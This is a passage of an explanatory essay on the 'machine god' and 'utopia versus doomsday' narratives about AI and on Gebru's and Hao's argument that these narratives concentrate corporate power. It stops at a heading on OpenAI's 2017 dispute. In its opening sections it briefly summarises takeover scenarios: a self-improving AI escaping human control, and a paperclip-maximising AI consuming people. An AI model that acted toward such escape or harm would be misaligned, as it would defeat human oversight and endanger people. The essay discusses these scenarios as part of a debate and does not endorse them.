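# The "machine god" and "utopia versus doomsday" narratives about AI, and the argument that they concentrate corporate power

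## What do "machine god" and "utopia or doomsday" mean?

"Machine god" is a mocking name used by critics of the AI industry for a future artificial intelligence that its builders expect to surpass people at nearly everything. "Utopia or doomsday" is shorthand for the two futures those builders and their funders often describe, in which AI either ends disease and poverty or wipes out humanity. The critics, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the journalist Karen Hao, think the two futures work as a single story that makes a handful of companies richer and harder to regulate. Many of the people who tell this story believe it, and some of them want those companies stopped.

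### The terms

Most of the dispute concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a proposed AI system able to do most or all of the mental work that people can do. There is no agreed definition more exact than that. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The earliest definition in a list from METR, a group that tests AI systems, dates from 1997 and covers machines "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Google DeepMind proposed five levels of AGI in 2023, and a system need only match unskilled people to reach the lowest. According to *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has admitted that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI, and Microsoft and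 OpenAI once defined it by a threshold of profit.

None of these definitions requires a system to be all-knowing or all-powerful, like a god. A system could meet OpenAI's definition by doing office and laboratory work better than people do.

The godlike part is superintelligence, a proposed system that would far exceed the best humans in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known book on it, and Ruby Thelot summarises the argument in *The AI Apocalypse* (2026). An AI reaches human level and starts to improve its own design. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, so it soon far surpasses people. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and the point at which AI escapes human control and comprehension is called the singularity. If the AI's goal then differs from what people want, people may be unable to correct it. Bostrom's example is an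 AI told to make paperclips that uses up the whole Earth, including people, as raw material.

Researchers use the term "alignment" for preventing this outcome by getting an AI system to pursue what people actually value. If alignment succeeds, the same runaway process is supposed to deliver the utopia. Both futures assume a machine that surpasses its makers, and they differ only in the goal it ends up with.

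An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru says she asked Elon Musk in 2015 whether climate change was the real existential risk. She recalls him replying that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. By that standard, an unlikely disaster that kills everyone can rank above a nearly certain one that many people survive.

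Two schools of thought give reasons for ranking them that way. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most, in present decisions. Together, they imply that if the future could hold, say, a trillion people, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives in expectation, more than most charities can hope to save. Critics answer that this reasoning can excuse nearly anything. In their version, as a Time profile of Gebru describes it, inequality and poverty become acceptable if they make the safe creation of AI fractionally more likely. Many effective altruists, however, donate to malaria prevention and don't use this calculation.

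Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose most limits on it. They tend to believe the promise of abundance and dismiss the warnings of extinction.

### The two futures in their makers' words

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges and Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. The founders described both futures in their founding statement (OpenAI, 2015), writing that it is "hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society" and "equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society" if people build or use it incorrectly. They argued that when such AI comes within reach, the world will need "a leading research institution" that can put a good outcome for all ahead of its own interest, and they hoped to grow OpenAI into one.

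Critics would recognise their whole complaint in those few lines, which argue from AI's enormous promise and danger to the need for OpenAI. But the same statement also committed the founders to making AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", encouraging researchers to publish, and sharing any patents with the world. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and even to stop competing with a safety-minded rival and start helping it if that rival came close to AGI first. OpenAI also argued there that advocacy would not be enough and that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", and it expected safety concerns to reduce how much it published. These documents contain evidence both for a bid for control and for a promise against it.

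Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a recent statement of the utopian side in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with those two and good governance "we can theoretically have anything else". In July 2025, Zuckerberg made a more modest promise, quoted in The Intercept (2026), of a personal superintelligence that would leave people more time for creativity, culture and relationships.

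The doomsday narrative was most prominent during one week in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to its rival Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI firms to slow down. Altman and Musk quickly agreed, according to *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, a news agency report in The Times of Israel. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

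The same person often voices both the utopian and the doomsday narratives. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that, on a podcast released on December 6, 2026, Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" and predicted nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold. In the same conversation, he said governments would have to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people. His confidence that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people was "not super-high". He called this a hard conclusion for a "natural-born tech accelerationist" to accept.

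The phrase "utopia or doomsday" oversimplifies some of this. Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* says the 2030s may be ordinary in the ways that matter most, with people still loving their families and swimming in lakes. It also warns that a small flaw in a chatbot can do a great deal of damage because hundreds of millions of people use it. Altman does consider outcomes between utopia and extinction, so the critics' complaint has to be that companies give those outcomes too little weight when they ask for money or for particular rules.

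### Where the religious words come from

People used religious language about AI well before ChatGPT. In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) compared popular books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He focused mainly on the roboticist Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who forecast that computer hardware would improve exponentially, that machines would match and then surpass human minds, and that people could keep up only by merging with them.

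Geraci found three elements in the ancient texts. Their writers felt alienated from the world as it was. They longed for a heavenly new world to replace it. And they expected human beings to receive purified bodies fit to live there. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, set out how the forecasts match:

- The alienation is from biology. Brains learn slowly, and bodies die.
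- The new world is one of computation. Moravec called it a "Mind Fire" spreading across the universe, and Kurzweil wrote of the universe "waking up".
- The purified body is a machine. People upload their minds into it and so escape death.

A split between mind and body lies behind all three, and the forecasters restate it as a split between software and hardware. Their timetable also follows a Christian one. Some Christians expect Jesus to reign on Earth for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem replaces the old world, and the forecasters expect technology to make a paradise on Earth before machines replace biological life.

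This comparison is mostly about heaven. Moravec and Kurzweil looked forward to the end of biological humanity as a kind of graduation, and extinction as a catastrophe plays little part in the parallel. Thelot extends it to people who fear AI, with a plot in six stages: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a moment when humanity's survival hangs in the balance, a rescue, and a utopia. The rescuer is God or a messiah in the religious versions and the researcher who solves alignment in the AI version. Giving a small group of technical people the role of saviour brings the religious comparison close to the critics' political argument.

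Thelot concludes that the resemblance makes the warnings less important for policy and more interesting as a sign of old anxieties. That doesn't follow, because a forecast can resemble scripture and still be right. Thelot's own illustration of the rescue stage is a team of scientists diverting an asteroid, and nobody would judge an asteroid warning by its plot. The parallel may help explain why these stories grip people and why believers are slow to give them up, but it doesn't settle whether the machine is coming. In the 2019 symposium, Syed Mustafa Ali criticized Geraci's account on different grounds, objecting that it left out the history and politics of race and colonialism, which Gebru and Hao would later emphasize.

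People use the religious words in at least three tones. Kurzweil used them as praise when he called a book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Musk used them as a warning in 2018, when he said that AI could become "an immortal dictator from which we would never escape". Some writers combine praise and warning. Robert Wright's 2026 book *The God Test*, reviewed in The New Republic's *Adopt AI or Die?*, presents AI as both a singular opportunity and an epochal threat.

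The critics use phrases like "machine god" mockingly. Gebru told Duran that she keeps having to explain to reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist". Hanna and Bender write of a "big, possibly benevolent robot god". In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accuses Musk, Altman and Amodei of marketing faulty, unreliable systems as "all-knowing". Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, writes that the pitch to investors in Musk's company SpaceX depends on the coming of "omniscient and omnipotent beings", but the adjectives are Maréchal's. Altman and Zuckerberg talk about abundance and free time in the essay and the video quoted earlier.

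### Who is arguing

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI until a dispute in December 2020 over a paper on the risks of large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that Google forced her out, and Gebru told Fortune (2020) that it fired her after she criticised its diversity record in a message to colleagues. Google says she resigned. Its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that Gebru had threatened to leave unless the company met certain demands, and VentureBeat quotes his reply, "We accept and respect her decision to resign". She later founded the independent Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and wrote a paper with the philosopher Émile Torres on the ideologies behind AGI, which they label TESCREAL.

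Karen Hao trained as a mechanical engineer at MIT and has covered AI for MIT Technology Review and the Wall Street Journal, according to the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao*. Her book *Empire of AI* (2025) likens AI companies to colonial empires. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, Hao calls people who expect AGI to bring utopia "boomers" and people who expect it to destroy humanity "doomers", and describes clashes between the two camps inside OpenAI.

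The critics are fairly closely connected. Alex Hanna is director of research at DAIR, and the linguist Emily Bender co-wrote the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google. Agreement among these three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

The researchers who warn of extinction include Bostrom, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and, since September, Coxon. Some work at AI companies, where they hope to make the technology safer. Others, including Yudkowsky, want nobody to build superintelligence.

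The company leaders who matter most here are Altman, Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg. They have the most to gain if the critics are right that these narratives concentrate corporate power. They also know more than outsiders about what their unreleased systems can do, so it is hard to dismiss everything they say as salesmanship.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is the best-known accelerationist. Hanna and Bender quote his prediction that AI will "crash wages" and produce a "consumer cornucopia" in which goods cost next to nothing to make.

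These people disagree in public about nearly everything that matters, and they are not a conspiracy. Yudkowsky, for example, would shut down the laboratories that Andreessen wants to leave unrestricted. A critic can accept all of this, because the criticism is about the combined effect of the two stories on the public. Gebru calls the combination a "coded message" that AI will bring utopia if the good people control it and apocalypse if anyone else does. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan (2025) similarly accuses technology's "prophets" of presenting a godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only ones able to keep people safe from it.

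The critics argue that the promise of utopia and the threat of extinction both lead the public to believe in a godlike machine that only a few companies can be trusted to build. They say this belief brings those companies money, authority and lenient rules, and draws attention away from the harm their products already do.

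## What does Timnit Gebru argue?

Gebru argues that AI company founders use both the hope of utopia and the fear of extinction to justify controlling the technology themselves. In her November 2026 interview with Duran, she delivered the "coded message" as a founder might, calling the founders "the good guys, the vanguards of humanity" and warning the public not to let anyone else control "this machine god". By calling the message coded, Gebru accepts that founders rarely state it openly, so she relies mostly on their actions as evidence.

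### Founders who warn and then build

Gebru described a pattern in their behaviour at a live event with Torres, which Truthdig transcribed as *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* It begins with DeepMind, whose founders set out to create AGI with money from Musk and the investor Peter Thiel. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Musk co-founded OpenAI as a more open alternative. By 2023 Microsoft was investing heavily in OpenAI, and Musk had left. He signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and started a rival company, xAI. Some of OpenAI's staff had also left to found Anthropic, with hundreds of millions of dollars from billionaires whom Gebru counts as part of one movement.

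When a member of the audience called Musk inconsistent, Gebru replied that he had been very consistent. In her account, he predicts an apocalypse whenever he loses control of a company that claims to be building AGI. She was wrong that Musk launched xAI the day after the letter. He launched it publicly in July 2023, nearly four months later, but he had registered the company about two weeks before the letter appeared, which supports her argument just as well.

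This pattern has two possible explanations. A founder who wanted power would warn about rivals and then compete with them, but so would a founder who sincerely believed that AGI was coming and that careless people were building it. Gebru seems to accept that many of them want to save the world, but she thinks their fears reflect their privileged position. She told Duran that such fears reminded her of billionaires who plan bunkers and worry about guards they could no longer pay. She said that people that privileged can't think of anything else that might attack them. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) records a similar charge from other critics, who say that elites dwell on extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them in any other way.

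Gebru also suggested a simpler motive to Duran. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted defence contracts, and she felt they were "amping up this rhetoric" for that reason. Almost immediately afterwards, she accused them of using the rhetoric as an excuse not to sell shares. This explanation predicts very little, because it would fit either a share sale or its cancellation.

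### A machine with no defined task

Gebru made her fullest argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper with Torres that the journal First Monday published in April 2024. They drew on the writings of leading figures in AGI, investigative reporting about who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. The human rights consultant Anuja Jaiswal (2025) summarizes their reasoning in a piece also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

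Part of Gebru's argument comes from engineering. Engineers test a product against the job it has to do. A team building a tool to transcribe Māori speech, for instance, knows what the tool is for, so the team can record speakers of different ages and regions, count the tool's errors, decide how many are tolerable and tell people where not to rely on it.

A company that sells a system for any task has no list of users, conditions and acceptable errors. Gebru and Torres call such a system "unscoped". They argue that it is unsafe because "one cannot design appropriate tests" to determine what people should and should not use it for. Enormous training datasets add to the problem, because developers are less likely to document or understand what is in them. Gebru and Torres apply this criticism to products already on the market. In their view, the quest for "a superior being akin to a machine-god"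 has produced today's chatbots, which are not AGI but which companies advertise as steps towards it.

This is the most persuasive part of the paper, and it doesn't depend on anything about religion or eugenics. Groups such as METR can test general-purpose models for dangers that somebody thought to look for, but they can't certify a system for uses that nobody listed. That is enough to support Gebru and Torres's claim about testing, but not their further claim that such a system is unsafe to build at all. A personal computer has no defined task either, and few people would ask its maker to test every use. Gebru and Torres would have to show that AI differs in a relevant way, perhaps because a chatbot gives medical or legal advice that its maker never reviewed.

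They propose that researchers build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) took a similar view in a position paper for a leading machine-learning conference, arguing that the emphasis on AGI weakens researchers' ability to justify the goals they choose. Their support is not wholly independent, since one of them, Margaret Mitchell, co-led Google's AI ethics team with Gebru.

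### The seven ideologies

If a system for everything is so hard to make safe, why did so many people set out to build one? Gebru and Torres don't think misplaced optimism explains it, since earlier attempts at AGI mostly failed and did real harm along the way. They look for the answer in seven sets of beliefs, which they abbreviate as TESCREAL. At the Truthdig event, Torres went through them roughly as follows:

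- **Transhumanism** holds that people should use technology to transform their bodies and minds radically.
- **Extropianism** was the first organised transhumanist movement, which formed around Max More's Extropy Institute in the early 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism** is a version of transhumanism that centres on AI's runaway self-improvement.
- **Cosmism**, in the modern form that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave it, adds the colonisation of space and the re-engineering of the universe itself.
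- **Rationalism** is a community, founded by Yudkowsky, whose members try to think more clearly and make better decisions.
- **Effective altruism** is roughly what rationalists arrive at when they try to optimise their morality in the same way.
- **Longtermism** is what effective altruists arrive at when they count everyone who might live in the far future.

Longtermists expect AGI either to make possible a future with vastly more people or to destroy that future, and Torres thinks this is why many of them are obsessed with AGI. Torres cited an estimate that 10^58 people could live in the part of the universe that humanity can reach, compared with 1.3 billion people in severe poverty today.

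Gebru and Torres began using the acronym for convenience, because they had to list several movements whenever they mentioned an influential person. Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected the singularity, worked closely with Goertzel and helped to found longtermism. The institute he ran at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

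Torres also gives substantive reasons for treating the seven movements as one. The later movements grew out of the earlier ones, with transhumanism as the "backbone". The same people belong to several of them and, Gebru adds, go to the same conferences. Their members imagine a similar future, in which people become digital, live forever and spread through space, and many of them treat morality as maximising some total. Torres was a longtermist for years before turning against the movement. In the later chapter *TESCREAL*, Torres goes beyond using the acronym for convenience and describes a single movement that dates from the early 1990s and has had enormous influence in Silicon Valley since about 2015.

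### The claimed descent from eugenics

Gebru wanted to write the paper because of eugenics. She had expected to find a faint connection between eugenics and AGI, and told the Truthdig audience that she was surprised to find "a direct link".

Gebru and Torres trace modern transhumanism back to eugenics. Francis Galton and the eugenicists who followed him tried to improve the human population by encouraging people with traits they considered desirable to have more children and trying to stop others from having any. The biologist Julian Huxley, a prominent member of the British Eugenics Society, helped to popularise the word "transhumanism". Globaia, a site that explains the paper to a general audience, dates the word to 1957. Huxley and others like him asked why people should stop at perfecting the species if they could transcend it. From the 1970s, genetic engineering offered a way to change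 people within one generation, without controlling who had children with whom. Gebru and Torres call this the second wave of eugenics, and modern transhumanism emerged from it in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Gebru finally links transhumanism to AI. In 2007, Goertzel co-edited what she calls the first book on AGI, and she found that he wanted to create what he called "transhuman AGI", a successor to humanity. She also places Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, in the bundle.

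Gebru and Torres say the movement inherited the first eugenicists' attitudes as well as their ideas. They trace its preoccupation with IQ to those eugenicists, and Torres says several leading longtermists have cited Charles Murray with approval. Murray is an American political scientist whose writing on race and intelligence Gebru, Torres and many other scholars consider racist.

### Safety as a way to avoid blame

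Gebru and Torres argue that companies that present AGI as a danger to be managed can call themselves "AI safety" organisations that protect humanity's future, and that this label gives cover to companies that are "creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability". They add that describing software as if it were a person makes it harder to see the company's responsibility for what the software does and for how the company treated the workers who helped make it.

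Longtermism adds a reason to excuse such things. At the Truthdig event, Gebru called the bundle "a secular religion" that suits billionaires, because under it they never have to give up their wealth to people alive now. Her example was a large racial discrimination case over the treatment of Musk's workers. In her telling, the ideology lets Musk believe that he is so important that he should be thinking about humanity's survival and needn't worry about discrimination in his factory.

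She also described the attitude of the bundle's members as guardianship. They expect to save humanity by building "the AGI god" and to guard humanity against an AGI that goes wrong, so they have a role in either future. *Views on AI aren't binary* notes that some critics think these origins undermine the moral and intellectual standing of alignment research as a whole. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which adopts Gebru and Torres's account, adds that the fear of an apocalypse hasn't stopped members of the bundle from developing AGI and that it "animates their quest to develop it first". The paper also argues that the humanity they hope to save leaves out Black people and other marginalised groups.

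### Does the bundle hold together?

Most published objections are to the TESCREAL bundle, and hardly any address the argument about testing. The most detailed one I know of is Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, which was published outside the academic journals.

Brennan grants that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky and the accelerationist Andreessen disagree about almost everything, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that humanity's descendants can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose common belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat people who share these assumptions as followers of one ideology. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism,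 and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies.

Gebru and Torres concede that the ideologies drive the race to AGI "even though not everyone associated with the goal" subscribes to them, which makes the claim harder to test. Their criteria for listing influential figures are even looser. According to Jaiswal, the list covers people who hold the ideologies "and/or" the techno-utopian vision that goes with them, so it can include Altman, Musk and Andreessen without evidence that any of them holds most of the seven ideologies. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* objects that the label lets critics attribute the worst traits of anyone it covers to everyone it covers.

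James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh object from the left in their article *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. In Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025), they discussed what an alternative to "bourgeois futurism" might look like. If a left-wing futurism is possible, an interest in transforming humanity doesn't by itself make someone an ally of billionaires. But "conspiracy theory" is too harsh a description of Gebru and Torres's paper. They describe friendships, funding and shared offices that were mostly in the open, and they don't need a secret plan to explain them.

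The history of eugenics supports Gebru and Torres's argument less than the personal ties do. Showing where a belief came from doesn't show that it is false, or that people who hold it today share the aims of those who held it first. Galton also devised the statistical measure of correlation, which medical researchers use without endorsing eugenics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to Gebru and Torres, tracing their talk of secular religion to Christian and political disputes of the early and mid-twentieth century. Those origins don't refute their argument, and Huxley's support for eugenics doesn't refute Goertzel's views for the same reason.

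Gebru and Torres have some evidence about the present. Torres notes that transhumanism is also called "liberal eugenics", meaning eugenics by individual choice, and argues that it would restrict freedom in practice. Bostrom's book on superintelligence discusses selecting embryos for intelligence, so "eugenics" isn't merely an insult. But much of people's horror at eugenics comes from forced sterilisation and murder, and using the word extends that horror to people who propose neither.

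The evidence of bigotry lacks a comparison group. Torres said that once you start looking for racist, sexist or ableist attitudes in these communities, "they sort of pop up everywhere". Such a search can show that some leading figures hold ugly views, but not that those views are more common in these communities than among, say, other academics or executives.

The disagreement over policy matters most for the claim about corporate power. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite halt to AI research, while Andreessen thinks people who delay AI will be to blame for deaths it could have prevented. Torres answered at the Truthdig event that both camps imagine the same techno-utopian future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone.

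That is a fair description of what they hope for, but what they do depends on how likely they think catastrophe is. Someone who thinks AGI will almost certainly kill everyone has no reason to want a trusted company to build it. Yudkowsky says nobody can control such a machine, which contradicts the "coded message" Gebru describes, that the right people can. Her reading fits Musk and the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic much better than it fits him. According to Brennan, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, which puts Torres closer to Yudkowsky on policy than Andreessen is. Gebru could still argue that Yudkowsky's warnings help the companies against his wishes, but that would be a claim about how the warnings affect the public, which a shared ancestry can't prove.

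Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts. The philosopher Toby Ord, a longtermist, puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand. A longtermist who believed that and saw no larger threat would treat climate change as an emergency. Longtermists worry more about AI because they think it is more likely to kill everyone. Someone with no interest in the far future could share that worry if AI might kill everyone within 30 years.

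In 2015, Gebru asked Musk about climate change. His answer combined a prediction that AI could kill every human being with a judgement that this possibility should outrank a disaster many would survive. Brennan is right that the prediction needs evidence about AI, but the judgement is philosophical, and Gebru has a point about it. She recalls someone telling her more than ten years ago that even a minuscule chance of extinction by AI should come before everything else. Brennan replies that hardly anyone reorganises their life around such tiny odds, and that longtermist philosophers treat such arguments as paradoxes to be solved. Large effective altruist funders also divide their money between present and future people. The extreme argument exists, as Gebru says, but it's a poor guide to how most effective altruists behave.

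### From eugenics to liability

In the autumn of 2026, Gebru's public argument was mainly about the law. On September 29, President Trump announced voluntary safety standards for AI at the White House, alongside Musk, Zuckerberg, Amodei and other executives (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). Two days later Gebru, who had recently won a Right Livelihood Award for her work on AI's harms, told Democracy Now! that the companies wanted "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage.

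Gebru's argument depends on whether AI is a product or an all-knowing being. Courts and regulators already know how to deal with a company that sells a faulty product. But if the company has created an all-knowing being, existing law looks inadequate, and the people who built it look like the only experts. Gebru doubts that today's systems are anything like all-knowing. At the Truthdig event, she urged people to focus on the "mundane day-to-day stuff" that agencies can regulate now, rather than grand claims about AI. She wanted companies to prove that they hadn't trained their systems on stolen data, to ask before using people's work, and to stop exploiting the workers who prepare the data.

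On October 10, the Chinese outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻, 2026) used the headline of its interview with Gebru to urge that "models out of control" not become an excuse for companies to escape responsibility. The concern goes back to the 2024 paper, because a machine that seems to have a will of its own is easier to blame than its maker. But the warnings could also work against the companies, since an executive who has publicly warned that a product might be catastrophic will struggle to persuade a court that nobody could have foreseen the damage.

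Gebru's first book, *Deep Unlearning*, may show how she now connects the ideology with the money and the law. It is due out in the US on February 16, 2027, according to Simon & Schuster's page for the book, and in the UK on March 2, according to Foyles' listing. Simon & Schuster describes it as part memoir and part manifesto, "as much about ideology as it is about technology", and says it will explain how "destructive ideologies and outsized egos" have done harm through technology. Verso's description focuses on her path from refugee to AI researcher, racism and sexism in Silicon Valley, and her departure from Google.

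## What does Karen Hao argue?

Hao reaches much the same conclusion as Gebru, but by reporting on one company. *Empire of AI* (2025) traces OpenAI's history from a small charity to one of the most commercial companies in Silicon Valley, and she argues that belief in AGI excused each step. In an author's note quoted by SuperSummary, she calls OpenAI's story "a prism" for looking at the wider industry.

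### How hope and fear both lead to control

The boomers and doomers Hao describes disagree about how quickly to build and release AGI. In a May 2025 interview with Democracy Now!, she said that both camps believe AGI is possible and near, and therefore want to control it themselves instead of democratising it.

That "therefore" depends on an unstated premise, that somebody will build AGI anyway. Without it, someone who thinks AGI is near and deadly could conclude, as Yudkowsky does, that nobody should build it. Altman stated the premise in an email to Musk on May 25, 2015, about half a year before they launched OpenAI. He wrote that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives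 (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation of the founders' correspondence.

Given that premise, boomers and doomers do both want to build advanced AI first, whether to secure the utopia or to prevent the disaster. Hao's analysis therefore fits OpenAI's founders well, but it doesn't fit the doomers who think governments could still stop everyone from building it.

Hao also asked people in both camps how AGI would produce the future they expected. A boomer told her that after AGI "everything becomes perfect". She asked how it would feed people who have no food now, and he wasn't sure, but thought it might help the middle class. When she pressed him, he suggested cash payouts but couldn't name an institution that would make them. The doomers told her that intelligence is computation, so enough data and computing power will reproduce it. They said digital minds could then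 share everything they learned without the misunderstandings that slow people down, and would become a superior species that might get rid of humans.

Hao calls both positions "quasi-religious" because she sees no scientific evidence that anyone can build AGI. The boomer she describes had clearly given little thought to who would get the money, but that has no bearing on whether the machine is possible. The doomers gave her an argument whose premises people can dispute, so their position rests on more than faith. Some believers also made forecasts that could be proved wrong. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, predicted that within three years AI would consistently win programming competitions, prove a long-standing theorem and completely solve robotics. He was years too early on the competitions and the theorem, and robotics remains unsolved, but he wouldn't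 have got that much right through purely religious belief.

### Companies and religions

Hao opens her book with a saying from Altman's blog post *Successful people*, which she dates to 2013. Altman wrote that he had heard from the technology executive Qi Lu that successful people create companies, more successful people create countries, and "the most successful people create religions." He added that the best founders are on a mission to create something closer to a religion, and that at some point a company turns out to be the easiest way to do it.

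When Hao retold this to Democracy Now!, she said Altman had concluded that "the best way to build a religion is actually to build a company". Her version sounds more like a plan than his post, in which he was explaining why big companies rarely come from pivots (changes of product partway through). The post is good evidence that Altman understood, two years before OpenAI, how strongly a mission can bind people to a company, but it isn't evidence that he later chose AGI as the religion.

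### The four parallels with empire

In an interview for Masters of Scale's *How today's AI giants mirror global empires of the past*, Hao described four ways AI companies resemble colonial empires.

Hao argues that AI companies act like empires, which claim resources that belong to others and reinterpret the rules so that the resources seem to have been theirs all along. She says companies do this when they collect whatever people have put on the internet, or train on artists' and writers' work and call it fair use. She cites an Indigenous researcher at Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, who told her that colonisers used to take his people's land and sell it back to them, and that companies now do the same with their data.

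Hao argues that AI companies also exploit labour, as empires do. OpenAI hired contract workers in Kenya to help build a filter that would stop its models from producing abusive text. One of them, Mophat Okinyi, spent his days reading sexual material, some of which OpenAI had prompted its own models to write. He had to sort it into categories, including the abuse of children, and grade its severity. He had been outgoing but became anxious and withdrawn, and he was too ashamed to tell his wife what the job involved. She left him, taking his stepdaughter, and texted that she didn't understand the man he had become. Hao extends the parallel with empires to the product, since OpenAI defines AGI as a machine that does most of the work people are paid for.

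The third parallel is control over knowledge. AI companies offer leading researchers more than a million dollars a year, and many have left universities to take these jobs. Hao compares this to oil companies employing most climate scientists. In an interview with Drilled, a climate news outlet, she also blamed OpenAI for spreading the idea that publishing AI research could be dangerous, which let the whole industry present secrecy as responsible.

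The founders' emails partly support her argument. In January 2016, three weeks after the launch, a correspondent warned Musk that publishing everything might make AI more dangerous. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as AI got closer and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". So the founders privately regarded openness as temporary almost from the start. But Sutskever wanted to end it because he feared that someone unscrupulous with enough hardware would copy the work and build an unsafe AI. He was writing privately to colleagues, which suggests that this was his real reason and not a cover story.

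Finally, Hao argues that an empire that presents itself as good needs an evil one to oppose. She says OpenAI has always pointed to a rival that must not get AGI first, and that it changes the rival when convenient, from Google early on to China more recently. Her recent example is OpenAI for Countries, a programme to install the company's hardware and software around the world as a democratic alternative to Chinese AI. Hao sees nothing democratic in it, because the company doesn't ask the public what data to use or where to put data centres.

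OpenAI's founders cited China earlier than Hao's account suggests. In July 2017 Musk sent Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, a news story about Beijing's AI ambitions and wrote that it was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and proposed that the non-profit add a for-profit company in 2018 and later become a government project. They were already considering a for-profit and used China as one more argument for it, which is the mechanism Hao describes.

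Hao argues that AI companies justify all this by invoking AGI. In *How AI Companies Became Empires*, de Haro calls AGI the theology of Hao's empire and reports that she compares it to the mirror in Harry Potter that shows people whatever they most desire. Hao told Drilled that Altman describes AGI to Congress as a cure for cancer and climate change, to chief executives as an employee they needn't pay, and to consumers as a friend or assistant. She says OpenAI staff joked that 13 employees would give you 15 definitions of AGI. This vagueness helps the companies, because nobody can show that they have failed to deliver something they never defined.

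### OpenAI's founding

Hao thinks Altman made OpenAI a non-profit because he entered AI late and couldn't match Google's money, so he needed a mission to attract researchers and public goodwill.

The emails support Hao's claim about recruitment. Three days before the launch, Musk wrote of the announcement that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent." He had earlier told the others to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid sounding "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. He had given at least $38 million by the time of the 2017 dispute, according to Fortune (2026). But the mission alone wasn't enough to recruit people. When Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing counter-offers, the founders raised salaries by $100,000 the day after the launch.

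A mission can be sincere even when it is used to recruit people, and Musk was at least as alarmed in private as in public. In February 2016 he told his colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

In a June 2015 exchange with Musk, which later became an exhibit in their court case, according to The Verge (2026), Altman said he wanted to use AI for "individual empowerment" and favoured a future in which many people had it. But he proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Where it wasn't obvious how to use AI for the good of the world, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk agreed to everything. The exchange is a clear example of Hao's argument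 about control, because the two men hoped to share the benefits of AGI widely but leave decisions about it to very few people.

### The 2017 dispute over control

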